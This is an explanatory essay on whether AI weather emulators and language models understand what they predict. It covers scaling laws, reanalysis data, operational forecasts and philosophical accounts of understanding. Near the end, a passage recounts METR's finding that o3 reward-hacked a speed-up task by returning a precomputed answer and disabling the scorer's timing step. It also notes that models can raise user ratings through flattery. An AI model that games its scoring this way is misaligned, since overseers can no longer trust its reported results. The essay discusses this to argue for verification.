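Testing a model from one training run isn't enough to show whether what it has learned carries over to new tasks. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared versions of the small language model Pythia that differed only in the random seed of their original training. The versions then received identical further training on facts about invented people, but their scores on questions that combine two facts ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Testing on one new task isn't enough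 either. In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) argue that whether a representation is reusable depends on the family of tasks, so researchers have to specify that family.

Testing this in a language model requires a subject where the state is known, different texts lead to the same state, and the answer isn't already in a textbook. Invented physics meets the last condition. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), language models choose experiments in a simulated world with a hidden force law, and the benchmark scores both their predictions and their explanations. This tests whether a model can discover a law during the task. To test what it had already learned, researchers would have to train it on descriptions of motion in such a world, without stating the law, and then measure how few examples of the force it needed to learn the force.

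## Are data and computing power enough without built-in physics?

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge, mainly because computing keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge brings quick gains that level off, whereas search and learning keep improving as machines get faster. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advises designers to build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetries, rather than the ideas themselves.

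This claim is about which methods perform best, and it would be true even if none of the winning programs understood anything. Chess is also an easier case than weather. The winning chess program had the rules of the game built in and relied less than its rivals on human strategy, whereas a weather emulator has to work without the equations of motion, which are the rules of weather.

### Sutton on language models

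Sutton denies that language models have world models. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a world model would predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. He said that language models mimic people, who do have world models. He added that events can prove a prediction about the world wrong, but nothing comparable shows what a language model should have said. Patel objected that the next token is itself a prediction that can turn out wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

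A weather emulator comes close to having a world model by Sutton's standard, because it predicts what will happen and its predictions can be compared with the actual weather. But Sutton also wants a system to keep learning when its predictions turn out wrong, and a typical emulator's parameters stay fixed after training, as a language model's do.

The line between what people say and what happens is less sharp than Sutton suggests. Text includes laboratory records and match reports, where the next words depend on events. Companies also train language models on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs, which either run or crash. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but says working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

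Sutton is also unsure that language models support his "bitter lesson". In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example. He said they make good use of enormous computation but depend on the internet's finite supply of human writing, which he expects to limit them.

### A plain network that matches GraphCast

Weather forecasting looks like another case of the bitter lesson. Meteorologists spent decades improving numerical models, and emulators without explicit equations caught up within a few years. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026), Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues tested how well a deliberately plain network could forecast the weather. They took the Swin Transformer, a design from image recognition, removed most of its refinements and trained it on ERA5 with a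 loss that treated all variables alike.

A version with 204 million parameters trained in about six hours on 32 processors. With some training on rollouts at the end, it forecast the weather of 2020 more accurately than HRES and about as accurately as GraphCast. The researchers estimated that training GraphCast had taken more than ten times as much computation.

Even this network had some geography built in. It received each point's position on the sphere, the height of the land and a map of land and sea, and its designers joined the eastern edge of the grid to the western edge. Other emulators have more built in: AIFS spreads its internal points evenly over the globe, SFNO represents the weather as waves that fit on a sphere, and Aurora processes the vertical levels together as a third dimension. This is the kind of knowledge about space that Sutton advises against building in, although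 none of it specifies how air moves.

### Physics in the training data

Much more physics reaches emulators through reanalysis. In its simplest form, data assimilation calculates each state in the archive as

$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y - H(x_b))$$

where $x_b$ is a short forecast from a physics-based model, $y$ is the set of new observations, $H$ converts the forecast into what the instruments should have measured, and $K$ determines how strongly the observations correct it. Suppose the forecast for a harbour is 10 degrees, the thermometer there reads 13, and $K$ is one third. The archive then records 11 degrees. If there were no observations in or near the harbour, it would record 10, the forecast itself.

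An emulator therefore learns partly from the output of a physics-based model, especially in regions with few observations. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) calls such emulators "essentially reanalysis emulators rather than standalone forecasting systems".

However, the emulators can't only be copying the physics-based model. ERA5 comes from an older and coarser model than HRES, so a perfect copy of that older model would be unlikely to beat HRES. The training loss compares each prediction with the next state in the archive, which new observations have already corrected. If the physics-based model always makes a certain coast one degree too warm, and thermometer readings always correct most of the error, a network can learn the corrected temperature. Lessig, Luise and colleagues (2023) argue in *AtmoRep* that, for this reason, a network trained on ERA5 can learn effects that equation-based models miss.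 It can learn them only where there are enough observations. Some of the emulators' advantage over HRES has other causes, such as coarse-graining and averaging.

Most emulators also depend on physics when they make a forecast, because they start from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. Dance (2025) points out that AIFS needs this estimate, as does ECMWF's physics-based model. An ECMWF poster says machine-learned models currently "cannot exist independently from the physics-based systems", and asks whether their training data will one day limit their skill.

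### Do built-in equations hold a model back?

NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale flow and learns the rest, tests whether built-in physics makes forecasts worse. Its developers at Google reported in 2024 that it was competitive with purely data-driven emulators up to ten days ahead, and its ensemble with ENS up to 15 days. It also did well in the physical checks described earlier, but it did not reproduce the butterfly effect, and hybrid models failed the rotated planet test.

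Built-in equations therefore don't seem necessary for accurate ten-day forecasts, or sufficient to make a model physically realistic in every respect. They do help models get some physical relations right, with no obvious loss of accuracy. This doesn't contradict Sutton, who accepts that built-in knowledge and learning can work together in principle. His prediction is about the long run, and these models that combine the two are only a few years old.

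### When the past weather runs out

The bitter lesson depends on performance continuing to improve with more computation. Researchers describe such improvement with scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size, its training data and the computation spent on it. Subramanian and colleagues trained networks with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, using computing budgets that differed by a factor of up to 1,000. On a fixed budget, a larger network can process fewer examples, so they looked for the best compromise at each budget. They found

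$$N \propto C^{0.584}, \qquad S \propto C^{0.431}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.217}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $N$ the best number of parameters, $S$ the best number of examples to process, counting repeats, and $L$ the loss. With ten times as much computation, the best network is 3.8 times as large and processes 2.7 times as many examples, and its loss is 39 percent lower. Halving the loss takes about 24 times as much computation.

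Subramanian and colleagues then trained two more networks, with 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters, using 5 and 37.5 times as much computation as the largest runs used to fit the law. Both performed worse than the law predicted. Their loss on the training years came close to the predicted values, but their loss on a year kept out of training levelled off. The larger network had gone through the archive about 14 times and had apparently begun to overfit, learning details of particular past days that didn't help it predict new ones. Standard remedies reduced the overfitting but did not lower the loss on the held-out year. The researchers conclude that a shortage of data is the most likely cause, though they can't rule out that further tuning would help.

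*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five established designs by fitting the loss to $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the amount of data processed during training.

| Emulator | $\beta$ | Loss after processing ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 31% of the original |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 35% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 37% |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 44% |
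| SFNO | 0.34 | 46% |

SFNO, which has spherical geometry built in, did not learn faster from additional data than the other designs, but the designs differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of built-in geometry. The networks also trained for less than one pass through the archive, so the scaling exponents don't show what happens when the data run out.

Yu and colleagues also found that GraphCast and SFNO forecast well with only one processing layer. They suggest that the weather's change over six hours is close to linear. If so, a network could score well on single steps without learning much about the nonlinear effects that matter later. However, Subramanian and colleagues found that deeper networks had a slight advantage at larger computing budgets.

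More computation also helps less with long forecasts. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to rollouts of up to ten days and found that the exponent for computation moved toward zero as the lead time grew. This is weak evidence of a fault in the networks, because chaos amplifies errors in the starting state and would cause trouble even for a network with perfect dynamics. These results are averages, and individual variables differed widely. For north–south winds near the surface, the relation between error and training data broke down after about a week.

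Counting numbers against tokens, ERA5 is comparable in size to the text used to train language models. Subramanian and colleagues used 71 variables at about a million points, so the archive's roughly 350,000 hourly states contain about 26 trillion numbers, and language models train on trillions of tokens. But the temperature in Paris at noon is a good guide to the temperature there at one o'clock and 30 kilometres away at noon, so ERA5 contains far fewer independent examples than numbers. Text is repetitive too, but it comes from millions of people writing about different things.

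Kiefer and colleagues cite an influential estimate that a language model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that rate, a trillion tokens can train a network with 50 billion parameters without repeating any text. The weather networks, with a few hundred million parameters, were already training on the archive more than once.

Waiting for more weather data won't help much, since each year adds only 8,760 hourly states, or 2.5 percent, to the existing record. Numerical models could simulate thousands of extra years, but the training data would then depend on the physics built into those models. AI companies face a similar choice about whether to train on synthetic text. Sutton calls relying on synthetic data a big mistake, because any program that generates it represents a tiny world compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, adds that human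 experts would still have to decide which data were good.

Their objection is less persuasive for weather, because physicists can simulate conditions that the archive lacks. The climate emulator that learned to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature did so from simulations designed for that purpose. Sutton's argument concerns what happens as computation becomes cheaper. If data are the scarce resource instead, built-in knowledge may become more valuable, because a network that already has a rule doesn't need examples to learn it.

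### Forecasts made directly from observations

Researchers can avoid reanalysis by training a network directly on measurements, though some systems still use it. *HealDA* (2026) describes a network that converts a short window of observations into a starting state for an emulator. The network replaces the physics-based model when making a forecast, but it learned from ERA5. FuXiWeather2 learns from both observations and reanalysis, using the reanalysis partly to keep its forecasts physically consistent. GraphDOP, the ECMWF model described earlier, uses no reanalysis.

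| System | What it learns to predict | Where its starting state comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | ERA5 | A physics-based analysis |
| HealDA with an emulator | ERA5 | Observations |
| FuXiWeather2 | Observations and reanalysis | Observations |
| GraphDOP | Observations | Observations |
| ObsCast | Maps learned from observations | Observations |

GraphDOP is part of ECMWF's AI-DOP project. In *An update on AI-DOP*, McNally, Lessig and colleagues (2025) reported the first skilful forecasts several days ahead made purely from observations. In its slides, ECMWF (2025) stresses that the predictions contain no explicit physics. It also acknowledges that AI-DOP still had many deficiencies compared with AIFS and the physics-based model, although it did about as well on some surface measures.

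Learning from observations alone can also produce a fairly good picture of past weather. According to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*, an observation-driven reanalysis had upper-level wind errors close to those of ERA5 at a comparable resolution. However, it was too humid in dry regions and had too little energy at small scales. ECMWF still recommends ERA5 and its successor, ERA6, for training AI.

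The last system in the table, ObsCast, covers only one region at a time and forecasts up to 18 hours ahead. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to estimate the weather between stations from satellites, radar and nearby measurements, then trained a second network to predict the resulting maps. Over the United States, ObsCast's errors near the surface were mostly smaller than those of HRRR, the national high-resolution model, although HRRR predicted temperature slightly better beyond 14 hours. ObsCast's advantage for rain lasted four to eight hours. Its errors grew along the northern border, probably because it received too little information about weather arriving from Canada.

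The first network was accurate at stations it had not trained on, and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned the underlying physics. It could instead have learned to interpolate well. The comparison with HRRR also somewhat favours ObsCast, because training on station data corrects the kind of local bias that HRRR has in its surface winds.

GraphDOP is better evidence that a network can learn dynamics without a physics-based model, because it forecasts the whole globe for several days and was trained without reanalysis. Zhao and colleagues say that global systems of this kind still lag well behind operational numerical models. It isn't clear how much of the gap is due to missing physics and how much to sparse observations or immature designs. ECMWF has not committed to doing without reanalysis. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (2026), by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, includes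 a diagram of a future purely machine-learned system that shows reanalysis, with a question mark, as a possible addition to the observations.

### Text is an organised record too

Language models, like weather emulators, learn from data that something with a world model has already organised. A person who writes "the glass fell and broke" has picked out the glass, ignored the dust in the air and put the events in order. ERA5 similarly turns scattered measurements into a complete state of the atmosphere.

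A network trained on such a record may still have a world model of its own, though Sutton's remark about mimicry might suggest otherwise. The networks trained on complete data from Lorenz 96 learned only from a program's output, yet they acquired its rapid error growth. A network can therefore acquire dynamics by imitating something that has learned them or has them built in, much as students learn most of their physics from other people.

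The parallel between text and reanalysis has limits. Observations correct ERA5 every few hours, but nobody systematically corrects text, which also includes fiction and lies. However, text often states rules outright, such as Newton's laws, while an emulator has to infer any rule from examples. The largest difference is that meteorologists can go back to the raw measurements, whereas all text comes from writers. A network trained on video or robot sensors instead would no longer be learning from language.

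Researchers could test whether a network learns physics from observations or inherits it from the model used to build the reanalysis by deliberately putting an error in that model. They could start with Lorenz 96, which needs little computing power. They would compute a true history with the usual constant push of 20, observe some variables often and others rarely, and then build a reanalysis with a faulty model in which the push is 16. One network would train on this reanalysis and another on the raw observations. If the first network's forecasts matched a push of 16 where observations were rare and 20 where they were plentiful, it would have inherited the error for the rarely observed variables and learned the true rule for the others.

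A similar experiment with language could use a simulated world where heavy and light balls fall equally fast, but all the narrators believe that heavy ones fall faster. The training text would contain the narrators' opinions and plain records of what happened. Researchers could ask the model to complete both a narrator's prediction and a record of a new drop. A model that only mimicked the narrators would get the record wrong, while one that had also learned from the events would repeat the narrator's mistake in the prediction but give the true result in the record. A second model, trained on the opinions without the records, would show how much the first could have learned from the narrators alone.

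## Does successful use settle whether the models understand?

Weather centres have begun to issue forecasts from emulators without waiting for scientists to agree on whether emulators understand the weather. The centres compared the forecasts with the weather that followed and kept their physics-based models running.

| AI system | In regular use since | Physics-based models beside it |
|---|---|---|
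| AIFS Single, one forecast (ECMWF) | 25 February 2025 | IFS |
| AIFS ENS, 51 forecasts (ECMWF) | 1 July 2025 | IFS ensemble |
| Google DeepMind's cyclone model (US National Hurricane Center) | 2025 hurricane season | Several global and regional models |
| AIGFS, AIGEFS and the hybrid HGEFS (NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency) | December 2025 | GFS and its ensemble, GEFS |
| FastNet (UK Met Office) | Still a trial in late November 2026 | Global Model |

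The IFS, or Integrated Forecasting System, is the physics-based system that produced the HRES and ENS forecasts described earlier.

### What the centres wanted to see first

ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day for about 16 months before adopting it, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). When regular service began, ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent. ECMWF also tested the ensemble version in real time against weather balloons, ground stations and ECMWF's own analyses, as Lang and Magnusson describe in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. It was up to 25 percent better than the IFS ensemble, but worse for wind near the ground when measured at stations. The article also lists known faults, such as traces of rain in deserts and false cold spells around the Red Sea more than a week ahead.

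AIFS has performed well since then. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of the IFS for forecasts several days ahead. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength. In October 2025 a committee of ECMWF's member states noted a small drop in the skill of AIFS and similar models over the previous year. Such a drop could come from a year of weather that was harder to predict or from a change in the data used to start the emulators' forecasts. ECMWF still calls the IFS "indispensable" for fine detail and for links between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system (*2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*).

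NOAA built AIGFS by further training a Google DeepMind model, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. In early tests, NOAA's AI ensemble gave useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than GEFS, its physics-based ensemble, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). HGEFS pools the members of both ensembles and consistently beat each of them.

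A less accurate model can still improve a combined forecast. Suppose one model's errors have a typical size of 10, another's have a typical size of 12, and the two sets of errors are independent. The average of the two forecasts then has a typical error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10^2 + 12^2} \approx 7.8$$

which is smaller than either. The real gain is less, because models share some errors, especially if they start from the same estimate of the current weather. But NOAA has a reason to keep GEFS even if the AI ensemble is better on its own.

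The Met Office has been more cautious. On average, its AI model FastNet has errors comparable to those of the physics-based Global Model, and in tests on Hurricane Ian and Storm Ciarán a new training method gave FastNet more realistic storm cores (Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*). Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, says the office will change its operations only after a model has performed well across a range of uses. It publishes a daily FastNet forecast with a warning not to base decisions on it (Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*).

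### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores forecasts by how much they improve on a simple baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Here $e_f$ is the forecast's error and $e_b$ is the baseline's. For tracks, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the storm's recent behaviour and the tracks of past storms but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. If CLIPER5 misses a storm's position by 300 kilometres and a forecast misses it by 90, the forecast has a skill of 70 percent.

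In 2025 NHC used AI models in its real-time forecasting for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble with NHC's official forecasts. DeepMind's track forecasts were slightly better in the Atlantic from 12 hours to three days ahead, and better in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. NHC's forecasters predicted the strength of Atlantic storms better than DeepMind at 12 hours and four days ahead, and about equally well at other lead times. The forecasters could consult DeepMind's predictions along with all the others, so the comparison doesn't measure people working without the model against the model.

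NHC's science officer at the time said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the center had tested the AI tools before relying on them. But he also called 2025 a season of experimentation, in which forecasters gained confidence in the models as they used them. Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica that October, was especially hard to forecast because weak winds were steering it and other models disagreed widely. DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as NHC's or slightly better, according to slides from NOAA.

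The gap in track forecasts then widened. Through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track errors five days ahead were as much as 30 percent smaller than NHC's, as Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The two forecast storm strength about equally well, and a weighted blend of several models did better than either. NHC gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts from jumping between six-hourly updates, because a jump can set off or cancel an evacuation. DeepMind's early tracks for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, had smaller errors overall than NHC's but jumped far more.

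On 9 October 2026 Hurricane Isaias hit Florida near the town of Destin. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first sent the storm toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. DeepMind's model forecast the storm's strength less accurately than NHC's blend did. NOAA's new AI ensemble and ECMWF's AI ensemble also forecast the track much better than their physics-based counterparts, which had the storm arriving a day or more late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). That comparison is preliminary and comes from HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leaving NHC. Isaias was also the only Atlantic hurricane of the year (NOAA, 2026, *Hurricane season wrap-up*), so most of the evidence for 2026 comes from weaker Atlantic storms and from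 the Pacific.

### Adopting a tool on its record

A forecaster deciding whether to warn people on a coast needs to know how often a model is wrong and by how much. Forecasters can learn this from the model's past forecasts without any theory of how it works. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The pragmatic answer is therefore to adopt a tool if its record is good and leave open whether it understands.

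People at the weather centres disagree about whether the models understand the weather. In *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report that AIFS predicted heavy snow on the US Gulf Coast four days ahead in January 2025. Such snow falls there about once a century, and they take the forecast as a sign that AIFS "has learnt a representation of atmospheric physics". The Met Office holds that AI models don't yet fully capture the physics and so may struggle with rare events. The snow forecast is limited evidence of understanding, because snowstorms are common elsewhere and AIFS may have applied what it learned from them, as GraphCast apparently did with Dubai's flood. Forecasters can use AIFS without settling the disagreement, since both sides accept the same scores.

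This approach works only if someone keeps scoring the forecasts against what happens. Weather is unusually suitable because the outcome is known within days and no forecast can influence it. NHC issues a forecast for every active storm every six hours and later compares each one with its best estimate of where the storm was. In 2025 it issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic. These provide less evidence than 240 independent forecasts would, because they covered only 13 storms, and a model that is wrong about a storm at noon will probably still be wrong about it at 6 p.m.

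The task also has to stay the same, and a change can go unnoticed at first. After AIFS went into service, it began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF's staff nicknamed "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) traced the fault partly to a new version of the IFS, which had changed the soil moisture values fed into AIFS. In effect, ECMWF had accidentally run an input intervention. In August 2025 it released a version of AIFS that fixed a rainfall problem, evidently this one. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways ECMWF's developers tried retraining AIFS for new inputs before the next large change to the IFS, in May 2026.

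Finally, forecasters need a fallback when the tool fails. A forecaster who saw rain pox could look at the IFS, or recognise that the rain made no sense. This protection is incomplete because AIFS starts from the analysis that the IFS system produces, so an error in that analysis can spoil both forecasts. It would also weaken if centres stopped maintaining their physics-based models, or if forecasters stopped checking one kind of model against the other.

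### When a good record isn't enough

A good record is least informative about rare failures. If a model fails badly on one day in a thousand, the probability that it gets through a whole year without such a failure is

$$0.999^{365} \approx 0.69$$

Forecasters using such a model would therefore usually see a year without a disaster. Covering the whole globe helps, because an event that happens once a century in any one place will happen about once a year somewhere among a hundred independent places. But this helps only to the extent that a model treats those places alike.

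Average scores can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. In 2025, AIFS's forecasts of the strongest wind in tropical cyclones were about 29 knots too low on average. When a storm intensified rapidly, the typical error was about 70 knots. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a second system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict and remove AIFS's errors. On the storms of 2025, it cut the average bias to about 2 knots and the typical error during rapid intensification to about 23. This shows the strength of the pragmatic approach, since nobody had to work out what AIFS had failed to learn about the core of a storm. But the correction applies to the errors of one version of AIFS, and a new version may make different ones.

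ECMWF can retrain AIFS as the climate slowly warms, and daily scoring of its forecasts should reveal any growing errors. But no one can score a climate projection for 2080 until then, so modellers have to rely on other evidence, such as whether an emulator separates the effects of carbon dioxide from those of sea temperature.

New uses also start without a track record. In December 2026 ECMWF introduced experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead (ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026)). A year contains only eight separate six-week periods, so evidence about the longest forecasts will accumulate much more slowly than for AIFS's ten-day forecasts. The developers can also test the model on past years, but only on years left out of its training. AIFS's success at ten days is only indirect evidence of skill at six weeks, when slow changes in the ocean and soil matter more.

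### Can language models earn trust in the same way?

Some uses of language models meet all these conditions. Suppose an insurance company has a model sort incoming letters by department. Staff can check a hundred random letters every day, the letters change little from month to month, and people can take over the sorting if the error rate rises. The company doesn't need to know whether the model understands the letters.

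Unlike weather forecasting, most chatbot use has no single task on which to build a record, since one person asks for an explanation of a lease and the next for help planning a funeral. If the explanation of the lease is wrong, the person may not find out for years, or ever. The developer may also replace the model in the meantime. ECMWF replaces versions of AIFS too, but it has daily forecast scores, and no daily score covers what this person asked. The popularity of chatbots is evidence that people find them useful, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they are wrong, because users don't notice every error.

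Language models can also affect their own scores. A hurricane forecast may change who leaves town, but it doesn't change the wind speed NHC scores it against. If someone leaves a job on a chatbot's advice, nobody will find out how staying would have gone. And if users rate the answers, a model can raise its score by flattering them.

A model acting as an agent can interfere with its own scoring. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step that the scoring program needed to measure the time. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was good at speeding up programs. Verifying an agent's score therefore requires examining how it got its results. Forecasters don't have to rule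 out this kind of interference when they score DeepMind's hurricane model, because the model can't affect the hurricane's path.

A lawyer or an experienced programmer can often serve as a fallback, but this becomes less practical as models take on work that would take a person weeks to check. Mathematics is an exception because a proof checker can verify even a 250,000-page proof. The case for relying on language models without settling what they understand is therefore strong for some tasks and weak for others, even when the same model performs them.

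### Is reliable prediction a kind of understanding?

One could also argue that a good record does settle the question, because understanding a system just means predicting it reliably. On this view, DeepMind's model understands hurricane tracks at least as well as NHC's forecasters do, though its understanding of hurricane strength is less impressive. Understanding would come in degrees, and anyone could measure it with the skill formula.

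But crude methods can predict well too. Babylonian astronomers used a cycle of about 18 years to predict when eclipses were possible, probably without any geometrical account of what causes them. Most people would say the Babylonians knew when eclipses happen but didn't understand them. A defender can reply that their predictions covered too little. For example, they couldn't use their cycle to predict what would happen if the Moon's orbit were different.

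Good scores on everyday weather don't show whether an emulator would be reliable in situations that have never occurred. When researchers removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, it could no longer forecast such storms, yet its scores for everyday weather hardly changed. Anyone who defines understanding as reliable prediction therefore has to say which cases the predictions must cover, since an emulator may forecast next week's weather reliably but fail when the ocean is four degrees warmer.

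### Causes and explanations

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) ask whether a world model is enough for human-level understanding. They use "world model" broadly, to mean an internal representation that tracks the state of things, captures causes and predicts consequences. They draw on cases from the philosophy of science in which the difference between those abilities and human understanding is clearest. They don't claim that the accounts of understanding behind these cases are the only correct ones.

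*I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, describes a huge network of dominoes whose falling tests whether 641 is a prime number. One domino will fall only if the network finds a divisor of 641 other than 1 and 641, and it never falls. A perfect simulator of dominoes would predict this, and could trace it to the neighbouring domino, which never fell either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but the simulator needs no concept of a prime number to make its prediction.

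An emulator can predict that a hurricane will turn north-east, but its output is a grid of numbers, with no statement that an approaching trough caused the turn. If understanding requires giving explanations, the emulator doesn't understand the hurricane, but neither does HRES, which also outputs a grid of numbers. Meteorologists work out the explanation by examining the forecast and running experiments with the model. For example, they might remove the trough from the starting state and see whether the storm still turns. They can run such experiments with an emulator too, as Hakim and Masanam did when they removed the water vapour around a young storm.

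On a less demanding view, understanding requires only a grasp of causes, whether or not the system can put it into words. Emulators meet that standard in part. Pangu-Weather's storm decayed in dry air as it should, but the rain pox suggests that AIFS had learned a false connection between soil moisture and rain.

Philosophers of climate science mostly ask whether a model helps scientists understand the climate, rather than whether the model itself understands anything. In *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models* (2020), Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger judge a model by how accurately and deeply it represents a phenomenon and how well people can grasp the model. They conclude that machine learning can contribute to understanding if its results fit what scientists already know and scientists can simplify the model enough to grasp it. Julie Jebeile, Vincent Lam and Tim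 Räz reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding climate change with statistical downscaling and machine learning* (2021). Their criteria include accuracy, intelligibility, agreement with background knowledge, and whether scientists can tell where the model stops being valid. They argue that machine learning differs only in degree from older statistical methods by these criteria.

By these standards, an emulator that forecasts well and explains nothing has high accuracy and very low intelligibility. Tests of physical balance help show whether it agrees with background knowledge, and tests on unfamiliar storms help show where it stops being valid. Researchers who search GraphCast's activations for features such as tropical cyclones are trying to make the model easier to grasp.

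Hurricane forecasters have a practical reason to want to know why the AI models are right. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing makes him and his colleagues "a little uncomfortable". A forecaster who knows why a model is usually right can sometimes predict when it will be wrong. For example, a forecaster who knows that an emulator relies on the water near a certain coast being cold can discount its forecast in a warm year.

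Language models present the opposite problem, because they can explain almost anything. A chatbot will correctly say that hurricanes weaken over cold water because they get their energy from warm water, but it may have learned the sentence without being able to apply it. Its explanation would be better evidence of understanding if the chatbot also correctly predicted what happens in an unfamiliar case that depends on the same cause.

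### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes in *Understanding as compression* (2019) that to understand something is to compress information about it into a form a mind can use. Newton's law of gravity, for example, replaces long tables of planetary positions with a single line. An archive of old weather maps compresses nothing, so on this account a forecaster who only looked up similar past maps would have little understanding.

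GraphCast does compress its data. Its training archive contains about 13 trillion numbers, or about 366,000 for every parameter in the network. The parameters can't reproduce the archive by themselves, though, because GraphCast needs a starting state and its predictions contain errors. A fairer measure adds the length of the model to the length of the corrections that its predictions need:

$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

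Suppose each number in the archive could take 400 values, and GraphCast's prediction narrows this to 20. Recording the right value then takes about 4.3 bits instead of 8.6. Over the whole archive, this saves about 50,000 times the space needed to store the parameters at 32 bits each. The true saving is much smaller because neighbouring numbers in the archive already resemble each other, but even a saving a thousand times smaller would be about 50 times the space the parameters take up.

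GraphCast therefore passes this test easily, but a network with a separate set of rules for every ocean might pass just as easily, because the extra rules would take up little space compared with what they saved. Compression is a better way to tell a general law from a bag of heuristics when data are scarce, since each additional rule then takes up more space than it saves. Wilkenfeld's account also requires the compressed form to be useful to a mind, and a human mind cannot use GraphCast's.

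At the commonly cited ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a typical language model compresses its training data less than GraphCast does and has far more room to store pieces of it. This makes it harder to rule out from the number of parameters that the model relies on stored text, but it doesn't show that the model does this.

Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer doubt that one standard will fit every system. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), they argue for studying distinct kinds of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. They expect large statistical models to do best where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge and performance matters most, and people to do best where knowledge is limited and causes are strong. Weather falls between these descriptions because it has both a huge archive and well-known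 causes. The emulators' lead in everyday forecasts fits the first description, while scientists' continued dependence on the equations for future climates, which have no archive yet, fits the second.
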